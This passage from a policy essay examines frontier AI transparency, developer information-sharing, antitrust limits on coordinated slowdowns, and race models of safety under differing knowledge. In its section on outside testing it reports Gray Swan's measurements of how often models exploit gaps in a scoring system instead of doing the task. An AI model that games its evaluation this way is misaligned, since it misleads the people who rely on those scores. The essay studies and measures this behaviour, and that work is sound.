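Readers also have to know that the company has something to disclose. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose publishing is free again, but customers think there is only an even chance that a given developer has run the test. Silence might mean a bad score or no score. If the developers that scored 20 and 40 stay silent, customers should estimate a silent developer's score at about 51, so both do better by hiding their results. This problem is severe in frontier AI because outsiders may not know that a model exists, let alone which tests its developer has run on it. It also gives developers a reason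 to skip tests they expect to go badly.

Milgrom and Roberts's conditions are no easier to meet. A company that wants to expose a rival usually can't see the rival's internal models. Companies may also share interests. If every developer uses the same weak safeguard and none wants stricter industry rules, none has a reason to report the weakness.

### What developers publish

The broadest measure of what developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard from researchers at Stanford and other universities. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from training data sources to acceptable use policies. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

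Changes in method probably explain part of the rise and part of the fall. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, in which the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For 2025 the researchers changed many of the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made the requirements for several stricter. They also added four companies, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last place with 14 points.

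The changes at individual companies are more informative. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points, which stricter marking could easily explain. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, and it is hard to see why stricter marking alone would hit these three so much harder. Wan and colleagues also found companies withholding information they had previously published. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

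These scores don't look like the result of unravelling, in which a company in the middle would keep losing trust until it published more. IBM scored 95, so a high score is possible, but the five members of the Frontier Model Forum that the researchers scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were all in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one. A company can apparently stay in the middle with few consequences.

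A high score wouldn't mean that a company had disclosed everything a regulator needs, either. The indicators cover a roadmap of future models and measures against the theft of weights, but not the gap between a company's best internal and public models or the share of its research done by AI.

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies also promised to publish a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that four more companies joined later, and that twelve companies had published such a policy at the time of its count. Developers can change a framework after publishing it, and *Silent Revision* (2026) sets out to measure undisclosed changes. Anyone who wants to hold a company to its framework therefore has to keep dated copies.

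If a company publishes nothing about a safety commitment, the public can conclude little about whether the company kept it. Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these into 30 indicators and searched for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Apple lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%. On the commitment to protect model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

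A zero here means that the researchers didn't find sufficient public evidence. A company might protect its weights very well but keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. They also question whether the commitment on weights suits companies that mostly don't develop models. So the study shows that the public can't distinguish a company that broke this promise from one that kept it in secret, but it doesn't show that 11 companies broke it.

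### What readers can check

Published test results are often hard to verify. Most companies in the index report evaluations of capabilities and risks, but Wan and colleagues found that the reports often leave out the details an outsider would need to repeat the evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Such overlap can inflate scores. Suppose 60 of a test's 200 questions appeared in the training data. If the model answers all 60 correctly, along with half of the other 140, the developer can truthfully report 65%, although the model gets only 50% on questions it hasn't seen. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency* found that only Meta described its methods in enough detail for outside verification, and that developers routinely left out the format of the questions and the settings they used.

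Model cards, the short documents that accompany models on download sites, have similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 of them on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, while about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that safety sections often include a warning that the model may produce harmful content but omit the tests, the failures testers saw, and the attacks that weaken its safeguards. Many cards also don't disclose whether another company's model was used to train the model, so users can't tell where its safety behaviour came from. These findings are weak evidence about OpenAI's or Anthropic's system cards, which are much more detailed, but they show that a document can easily mention safety without including anything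 readers can check.

Governments sometimes read disclosures as potential customers. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks AI vendors to fill in a form with 23 open questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them. Vendors described the purpose of their products well, and 16 of the 39 forms got top marks for this. But 21 forms gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a performance measure. None of the evaluations that vendors reported used a public dataset.

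Some vendors treated the form as advertising. One answered a question about performance by reporting a 70 to 90% cut in the time needed to write reports, which doesn't measure how often the reports were wrong. Others worried that competitors could read the forms in a public registry or obtain written answers through public records requests. Vendors that built on another company's model often couldn't answer questions about its training data because they didn't know. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that governments should use the forms to start a conversation and combine them with audits and tests.

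The vendors interviewed had 200 employees or fewer and sold products for tasks such as analysing surveys. A frontier developer has more staff to answer questions and knows much more about its own model, but it also has more valuable secrets. The interviews suggest that vendors gave vaguer answers because the answers would be public, so a company might tell an official more in confidence than it would publish, although the study didn't test this.

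Public scrutiny works much better when outsiders can test a product themselves. UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes tests by Gray Swan, a start-up, of how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the conclusions. It has developed other tests with Nvidia, a possible conflict of interest, but an Nvidia model did worst in its tests of resistance to hidden instructions. Customers and journalists can use results like these without trusting the developers, but Gray Swan can't run such tests on a model that exists only inside a company.

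### Whether anyone acts in time

Public information about a model can arrive late, as GPT-4o's system card did, or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Even a card published on the day of release comes too late for anyone who thinks the company should have delayed the release.

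Developers may never publish a model card for a model they don't release. Charnock and colleagues consider two remedies, which are adding a section on internal models to the cards of released ones or publishing a separate report at regular intervals. The first is easier for developers because they already write the cards. Charnock and colleagues prefer the second because the risks from internal use continue between releases, and because a regular report doesn't depend on companies continuing to publish cards. Even with regular reports, the public would learn about internal models weeks or months late.

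Some evidence suggests that outside pressure changes what companies publish. When the index researchers asked for reports in 2024, every company they had also scored in 2023 published something new. But the scores of several large companies fell in 2025, so the pressure either weakened or stopped working. The three highest scorers that year, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may be better than consumers at demanding answers before they sign a contract. However, businesses have limited reason to ask about dangers that fall on everyone else. A bank cares much more about whether a vendor will keep its data private than about whether the vendor's unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen.

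Even perfectly informed shareholders would accept more risk than the public should, because they bear only part of the potential harm. If a developer worth $500 billion takes a risk that could cause $5 trillion of harm, its shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, which is at most a tenth of that harm. Voters bear the harm, but they act through elections every few years, while Anthropic's automation index rose sharply within six months. Journalists can move faster, but they usually depend on a leak or an announcement to learn about internal models.

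### Publishing nearly everything

Many of these failures happen because developers choose what to publish. The most far-reaching proposal for disclosure, which would take away most of that choice, is part of AI 2040, a scenario and plan published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the plan, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and let each other verify that they are doing so. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that its first principle is to buy time and its second is "total research transparency", in place of rival projects that keep their research secret. A commentary, *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes this openness as the main way the plan's regulators would decide on rules.

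The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* divides data centres into two types. Inference centres would only run approved models for customers. Research centres would train new models and keep most of their records, including code, prompts and the reasoning that AI systems write out as they work, in a database open to inspection. Model weights and some training data would stay in a second database that no human could view directly. Anyone could request material from the first database or pay to run an experiment on a partly trained model. Everything that left a research centre would go into a free public archive.

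To protect the weights, the centre would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. A thief who could use the whole connection would need about 12 days to copy out a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. If the thief could hide stolen data in only 1% of the traffic, it would take more than three years.

The main reason for this openness is to improve decisions. Under present levels of secrecy, a few officials would have to judge which capabilities are too dangerous and which training methods to ban, and the only experts with up-to-date knowledge would work for the companies those officials were regulating. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* accepts that showing the evidence to rival companies would help, since each would gladly point out another's recklessness, but expects them all to remain biased against rules for the whole industry. Milgrom and Roberts's condition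 leaves this gap when interested parties agree. Publishing the evidence would bring in people with other interests, such as academics, campaigners and foreign governments, and let many more researchers study the latest models. The plan also expects publication to weaken the incentive to race.

The second reason for public disclosure is to make power harder to abuse. A company could train a model to favour its own political interests, or those of a government pressuring it, without telling users. Government auditors might be too busy to notice, or might share the bias. If the training records are public, anyone can look for the bias. Courts and voters could also judge whether a regulator that punished a company was enforcing the rules or retaliating.

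Wider scrutiny could make violations much easier to find. If government auditors had a 50% chance of noticing an illegal training run, and each of 100 outside groups had an independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one of them would notice it would be about 93%. Real outside groups would tend to look in the same places, so the gain would be smaller. But a company planning to cheat would still struggle to predict everything they would look for.

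The obvious objection is that the plan spreads dangerous methods and trade secrets. The plan gives very rough estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% if researchers worked inside a secure site and only edited reports came out, and 14% if the researchers couldn't leave. It stresses that these estimates don't come from security experts. The plan accepts the extra leakage on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater worry than secret projects, and that it is extremely difficult to keep algorithms from the best state-backed spies anyway.

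The agreement's main protection against leaks is that it would limit the development of new algorithms, leaving little to leak. Without such an agreement, companies would keep finding better methods, and publishing them would give each one to anybody with enough chips. The objection to publishing becomes stronger if researchers find a far more efficient way to train models, because a secret project could then use it on a computer too small for inspectors to notice. A company would also have less reason to spend billions on research that its competitors could copy at once. This may be welcome in a plan to slow progress, but it gives the leading companies a strong reason to oppose the plan. The plan predicts resistance from them and from much of the US executive branch.

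They also recognise the danger of safety theatre. As in Dye's model, a company that can't hide embarrassing results may avoid the experiments that might produce them, such as tests of whether its AI systems misbehave.

Even this plan requires governments to have their own access. American and Chinese auditors would use monitoring devices in the data centres to make sure that companies recorded their activities in the databases. Otherwise a company could run a forbidden experiment and leave it out of the records, and the millions of people reading them would not see it.

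### Which facts publication supplies

Without such a plan, a regulator can learn a good deal of what it needs to know about released models from published information, but much less about everything else.

| What a regulator needs | What publication can supply | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The best model in the company | Scores for released models, which outsiders can often check | The size of the current lead over public models |
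| Training runs and release dates | General roadmaps | The size and start of each run, and early notice of changed dates |
| AI's share of the research | Companies' own measures | A check on them, and a common definition |
| Strength of safeguards | Outsiders' attacks on public products | Versions without filters, and details of internal monitoring |
| Security of the weights | Broad descriptions of policy | How well the defences hold against a skilled attacker |
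| Incidents | Events that outsiders notice or companies announce | Near misses inside the company |
| Resources for safety | Testing times that companies choose to report | Comparable figures, early enough to object |

Developers could fill some of these gaps at little risk to themselves by publishing how long they tested each model, how many incidents they recorded per million hours of use, and what share of changes to their training software had human review. Readers would have to take most of these figures on trust, but a false one would be on record, where a former employee or a later auditor could contradict it.

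Other facts, such as security weaknesses and the dates of future training runs, would help thieves or competitors as much as they would help a regulator. Better reporting standards can't remove this conflict, because anyone can read a public document.

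## Whether sharing among developers is enough

A working method for getting past a model's safeguards is dangerous to publish, but the few companies that could repair their own models need to see it. By sharing it only with those companies, a developer can warn them without helping attackers. Different developers' models often have the same weaknesses, so one company's discovery can help them all. If each of six developers has an independent 20% chance of finding a certain attack in a given month, a company working alone will usually miss it, but there is a 74% chance that at least one will find it and can tell the others.

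### Warnings that double as business secrets

The easiest information to share helps a competitor protect its own model and reveals little about the sender's. A release date does the opposite.

| What a developer shares | What a competitor can protect or test with it | What it reveals about the sender |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that gets past a filter | Its own filter | That one safeguard failed |
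| Signs of an attempted theft | Its own access controls | Who is attacking the sender |
| A method of testing for a dangerous capability | Its own models | Which dangers the sender looks for |
| A dangerous result from an unreleased model | Its next model | That a stronger model exists, and roughly how strong it is |
| A planned release date | Almost nothing | When a competitor must release to be first |

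Sharing among developers is hardest for results from unreleased models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities. Some, such as helping to build weapons, have few paying customers, but others, such as planning over long periods and building new AI systems, are among the most valuable things a model can do.

Suppose a developer warns its competitors that an unreleased model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. A competitor whose best model does the same only for four-hour tasks learns that it will soon need better ways to supervise autonomous work. If this task length doubles every four months, the competitor also learns that it is about four months behind, so it may hurry to catch up.

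The developer could instead send the test and a description of the safeguard that failed, without the score or the date. This is often the best compromise, but the recipient can't tell how urgent the warning is. Sending the warning anonymously through an intermediary wouldn't help much, because in a group of six, each recipient knows that it came from one of the other five companies and can probably guess which of them have a model that strong.

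### What developers have shared so far

The main private channel is run by the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), founded in July 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; xAI and the Chinese developers are not members. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all the members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and "capabilities of concern", including cyber-offence and model autonomy, so the hard case is within its scope.

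In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared the kinds of information their information-sharing agreement covers, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and had used it to make their models safer. The Forum didn't identify any specific warning or fix, or mention a result from an unreleased model. The full agreement isn't public, so a commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* couldn't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

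Companies also seem to have shared information about adversarial distillation, the unauthorised copying of a model through its answers. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, a weak source that relays an April 2026 Bloomberg report, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchanging ways to detect it. One reason to do this is safety, since the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. But the companies were also protecting their products, so this is weak evidence that they would share information if it meant giving up an advantage.

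In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the external safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its o3 and o4-mini models refused less but made more mistakes.

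The tests gave the public and both companies independent knowledge of the models, but they covered only models already on sale, and each company needed the other's permission to run them. That summer, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, although Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing.

The only warnings that outsiders know of after the incidents of July 2026 were public. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before it knew whose agents were responsible, and that OpenAI came forward five days later. Neither the Forum nor its members have said publicly whether a private warning circulated first.

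OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind started talks on AI safety. An OpenAI spokesperson dated the discussions to July, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the talks in September but gave no details. Newsbeast's *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* adds that the companies had published no joint text and hadn't said whether they would exchange test results.

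### Why competitors can't freely discuss their plans

Competitors that know one another's plans can stop competing without agreeing to. Suppose developer A would prefer to release a model in December but plans to release it in October because it fears that B will be first. If B tells A that it is also planning for December, A can wait, and customers get its model two months later than they otherwise would. The delay may make the public safer if A spends it on testing, but A could also delay for any other reason once it knows B's plans.

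In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but exchanging information isn't automatically unlawful. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that the effect of an exchange on competition depends on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. The legal risk is low when the figures are old and averaged across many companies, and high when a company tells a few close competitors its future plans. European law is at least as strict. The EU's Court of Justice held in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) that a single meeting can be enough for an infringement, in a case about five mobile operators that had discussed what they paid their dealers.

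A joint slowdown is riskier still, because the companies would be agreeing to limit what they produce. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes two tests that American courts use. Under the "rule of reason", a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But a court treats a bare agreement to restrict output as illegal "per se", without considering its benefits. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason to companies that jointly fund safety research and each set their own timetables, but they might well apply the per se test to companies that simply agree to slow down.

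A safety motive may not protect an agreement among developers from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and left that question to Congress. An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be both the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

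### Amodei's call for coordination

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks developers to admit outside evaluators, and then asks companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits to development. Holland & Knight give an example of how this might work. If a model could exploit software flaws by itself at some agreed success rate, its developer would have to show that the model was aligned before developing it further or releasing it. Amodei also suggested limits on training compute, the kinds of training run, and the use of AI to improve AI. He acknowledged that some of this would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver.

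Lehane said that OpenAI needed no waiver for its talks with Anthropic and Google, but those talks appear to differ from the ones Amodei's waiver would cover. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reports that the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei's waiver as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

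*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* on 18 September, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI's newer name) of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to proceed without one as evidence of intent. These are only allegations, but a lawyer who reads them may well advise a company to say less to its competitors, even about safety.

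Critics also doubt the companies' motives. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said the request for an exemption sounded like "moat digging", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. How much this matters depends on what the companies would agree to. A limit on the largest training runs would mainly restrict the companies that can afford them, but costly tests for every new model would be much harder on a small entrant than on Anthropic.

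### What a government could do

The easiest remedy is guidance from regulators. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee that companies need to know what security information they may share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Regulators could say in advance that companies may exchange attacks, repairs and test methods, but not release dates. Guidance would do little to protect companies that agreed to slow down together, because regulators can't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

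Congress could go further and pass an exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow one, which Asianet Newsable describes as covering information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. It would protect warnings but, on this description, not an agreement to slow down. A broader exemption could protect such an agreement, but it would also let a few companies decide together how fast their own market should move.

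The third option is a neutral collector, which would receive each company's information and give the others only what they need. US competition agencies once had a guideline for such surveys, first written for health care. They would normally not challenge a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and every figure combined data from at least five companies, none of which supplied more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew the guideline in 2023, and it would suit frontier AI poorly anyway, because there are barely enough developers and data three months old would be badly out of date.

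A government agency that collects current data could use it without passing it on, like the official who compared two developers' test schedules. But telling one developer that the other had promised to wait would recreate the exchange that the law forbids. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a version in which one auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. That would keep the results from competitors, but the promise to pause would still be an agreement between them. In another version, the law requires each developer to test and pause, which largely avoids this problem because the companies are obeying a rule they didn't make.

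### Peers as a substitute for a regulator

Competing developers have some advantages in protecting safety. They understand frontier models better than almost anyone else, and they can act on a warning within hours. They also have a reason to prevent a disaster at any one company, since it could lead to public anger and strict rules for all of them. When the problem is an attack or a faulty safeguard, telling each other directly may well work better than reporting to a government that would then have to tell the other companies.

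But no developer can make another share information, repair a model or delay a release. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of getting developers to secure their models. It rates self-regulation with voluntary government collaboration low for both security and likely compliance. It rates government-enforced standards high for both, but also as the most burdensome option. These ratings are judgements based on interviews and on seven compliance regimes in other American industries, and they concern security rather than safety in general. Amodei himself thinks regulating all US frontier companies would be the most effective way to slow development, because it would cover companies that won't cooperate (quoted in *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, The American Conservative).

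Developers also have reasons not to report one another's failures. A company that reports a competitor can expect the competitor to report it in return, and to stop sending it warnings. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine uses of shared information that the Forum's agreement permits, such as improving safeguards and designing evaluations, and telling a government isn't among them. Unless the agreement's full text has an exception, a member that learned of a serious danger at another company might break the agreement by alerting officials.

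The Forum wants sharing among developers to stay separate from reporting to the regulator, because companies will share less if anything they say can trigger a legal duty to report. This concern is sensible, but the Forum would also leave many near misses to voluntary sharing, so competitors might learn of them while the regulator did not.

In June 2026 Meserole told the subcommittee that the latest models' cyber abilities followed a long trend and shouldn't have surprised anyone, but that policymakers had been relatively unaware of the trend. By then the six companies' agreement had been in place for more than a year.

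## What knowledge of rivals does to caution

If all developers disclosed the state of their projects, each would learn how close its rivals are. A developer that finds it is far ahead can spend more time on safety tests, while one that finds a rival a week behind may skip the last few. Examples alone don't show which effect is larger, so researchers have built mathematical models of races in which competitors know differing amounts about one another.

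Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, concluded that danger rises as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. They call this an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread raises expected harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) credits Thomas Schelling's 1960 work with the more general point that information can have negative value when people react to one another. The 2013 result depends on strong assumptions, and later models have narrowed it considerably.

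### The 2013 model

Suppose n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers cause no harm.

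A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The number μ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 10, that point rarely changes who wins, but if μ is 0.5, the least capable team can beat the most capable one by being reckless enough.

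Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium in each of three states of knowledge. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing to a rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the higher chance of winning raises the team's expected payoff by εes/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

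If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are more careful than weak ones, because they will probably win without taking risks. Weighing the gain against the loss as before gives s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, so a disaster is likely only when every team is weak.

When everyone knows everything, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. It therefore lets the leader win only if s is no greater than Δ/e, and the leader chooses exactly that level (or 1, if its lead is at least e). Even a very capable leader will take hardly any precautions if its rival is close.

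Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the overall probability of disaster.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | c/(en − e + 1) | 1 − μn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)], plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] if μ > e |

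### Two worked races

The effect of public knowledge depends on the numbers. The table below applies the formulas to two races, each with two teams.

| Race | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals, skill matters more (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| Milder rivals, recklessness matters more (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.778 | 0.667 |

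Making capabilities public raises the risk between the bitter rivals. Suppose their capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team expects to win and sets its safety at 0.95, so the risk is 5%. Once both capabilities are public, the stronger team sees that its lead is only 0.1, so it cuts its safety to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%.

Public knowledge can also help these rivals. If their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, a leader that knows only its own capability chooses safety of 0.45. If it also knows its rival's, it chooses 0.8, and the risk falls from 55% to 20%. But such cases don't make up for the danger in close races. At μ = 2, the lead is small enough in three quarters of races for a fully informed leader to give up some safety. Private knowledge is very dangerous only when both teams are weak, which becomes rare much faster than close races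 do as μ rises. Doubling μ divides the chance that both teams are below a given level by four, but only roughly halves the chance that the second team is within a given distance of the first.

Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge between the milder rivals. Even the strongest possible team has a capability of only 0.5, and it sets its safety at 0.33 if it knows nothing about its rival. The average winner under private knowledge sets its safety at 0.22. With public knowledge, the average lead is about 0.17, and because e is 0.5, the leader can choose safety equal to twice its lead, or about 0.33 on average.

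The lower enmity accounts for the difference. If e were 1 and μ still 0.5, the risk would be 0.833 whether capabilities were public or private. Halving e doubles the leader's safety when capabilities are public, but raises it by only a third when they are private. A second team that doesn't much mind losing is a weaker threat, but the leader can take full advantage of this only if it knows how far behind that team is.

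Companies might therefore lower the risk by agreeing in advance to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such an agreement to the 2013 model. Every team promises that, if it wins, it will donate a fraction of the prize to causes that all the teams value to some extent. If the bitter rivals pledged half the prize, and each valued donated money 80% as much as money it kept, their enmity would in effect fall from 1 to about 0.56. With public knowledge, the risk would then fall from 0.417 to about 0.25. Bova and colleagues also find that companies would rarely want to withdraw from the agreement after learning one another's capabilities.

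In both races the teams are safest when they know nothing, but nobody could turn that into a policy, because developers constantly test their own models and need to. The knowledge in the 2013 model also concerns only who is likely to win. A warning that a certain trick defeats a safeguard is a different kind of information, so the model gives no reason to keep such warnings from competitors.

The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five bitter rivals instead of two, and μ still 2, the three risks become 0.6, 0.667 and 0.672. The risk with private knowledge is now double what it was with two teams, and making that knowledge public adds less than one percentage point. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar result from a recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry into more companies shifts a fixed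 pool of resources towards speed.

### When the leader can lose

In the 2013 model, a team that is ahead by a hair wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, think this is too strong an assumption, because research always involves luck. They consider two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system, and make the outcome a matter of probability. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

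1/(1 + exp[−m(k₁ − k₂)]).

The number m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance affects who wins. If m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, as in the 2013 model.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
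| 6 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99% |

This makes a large difference when two states know they are level. In the 2013 model they drop all precautions, because the smallest cut in safety turns a tie into a certain win. With the payoffs that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, level states choose safety of 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. If e is 0.9, they are completely safe when m is below about 2.2, but their safety falls to 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.11 at m = 20.

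Emery-Xu and colleagues compute the overall risk for μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. When m is close to 0, neither public nor private knowledge leads to any risk. Private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge as m rises towards 6, but less dangerous above 6. They also prove that complete ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge.

The order changes because close rivals who know they are close respond faster to changes in decisiveness than a weak state that doesn't know its rival's strength. The close rivals cut safety only because a small cut is very likely to win the race. If luck plays a larger part, the cut helps less, and both become more careful. The weak state suspects that it is behind, and keeps taking risks that it might avoid if it knew its position was hopeless.

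The threshold of m = 6 does not hold in general. The 2013 formulas, which correspond to unlimited decisiveness, give almost the same risk, about 0.495, for these values of μ and e whether capabilities are public or private. For the bitter rivals in the table above, where skill matters more, public capabilities are considerably more dangerous than private ones at the same limit.

In a plain-language summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give their main conclusion as being that publicity is not an information hazard unless the race is highly decisive. They give the example of graphite, which Enrico Fermi was the first to use to slow neutrons. Soviet scientists, though behind, had made the same discovery but failed to apply it. Because of this kind of luck, a small lead in skill can't guarantee victory.

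*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) also gives the stronger side a probability of winning rather than a guarantee, and the smallest advantage ensures a win only as uncertainty disappears. The criticism of the 2013 result is convincing, at least for a market in which the second company to release a product can still sell it. The original result still serves as a warning about races in which a tiny lead is worth almost everything.

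It's hard to say how decisive the frontier AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness in a new field, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high decisiveness when a technology iterates on an existing one. Frontier developers do iterate on known methods, which suggests high decisiveness, but several have sold competing products for years and no lead has yet ended the contest. AI R&D automation could make the race more decisive if a slightly better model lets its owner build the next one much sooner, and a disclosure rule that lowers risk today might then raise it in a few years.

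### Losers who cause disasters

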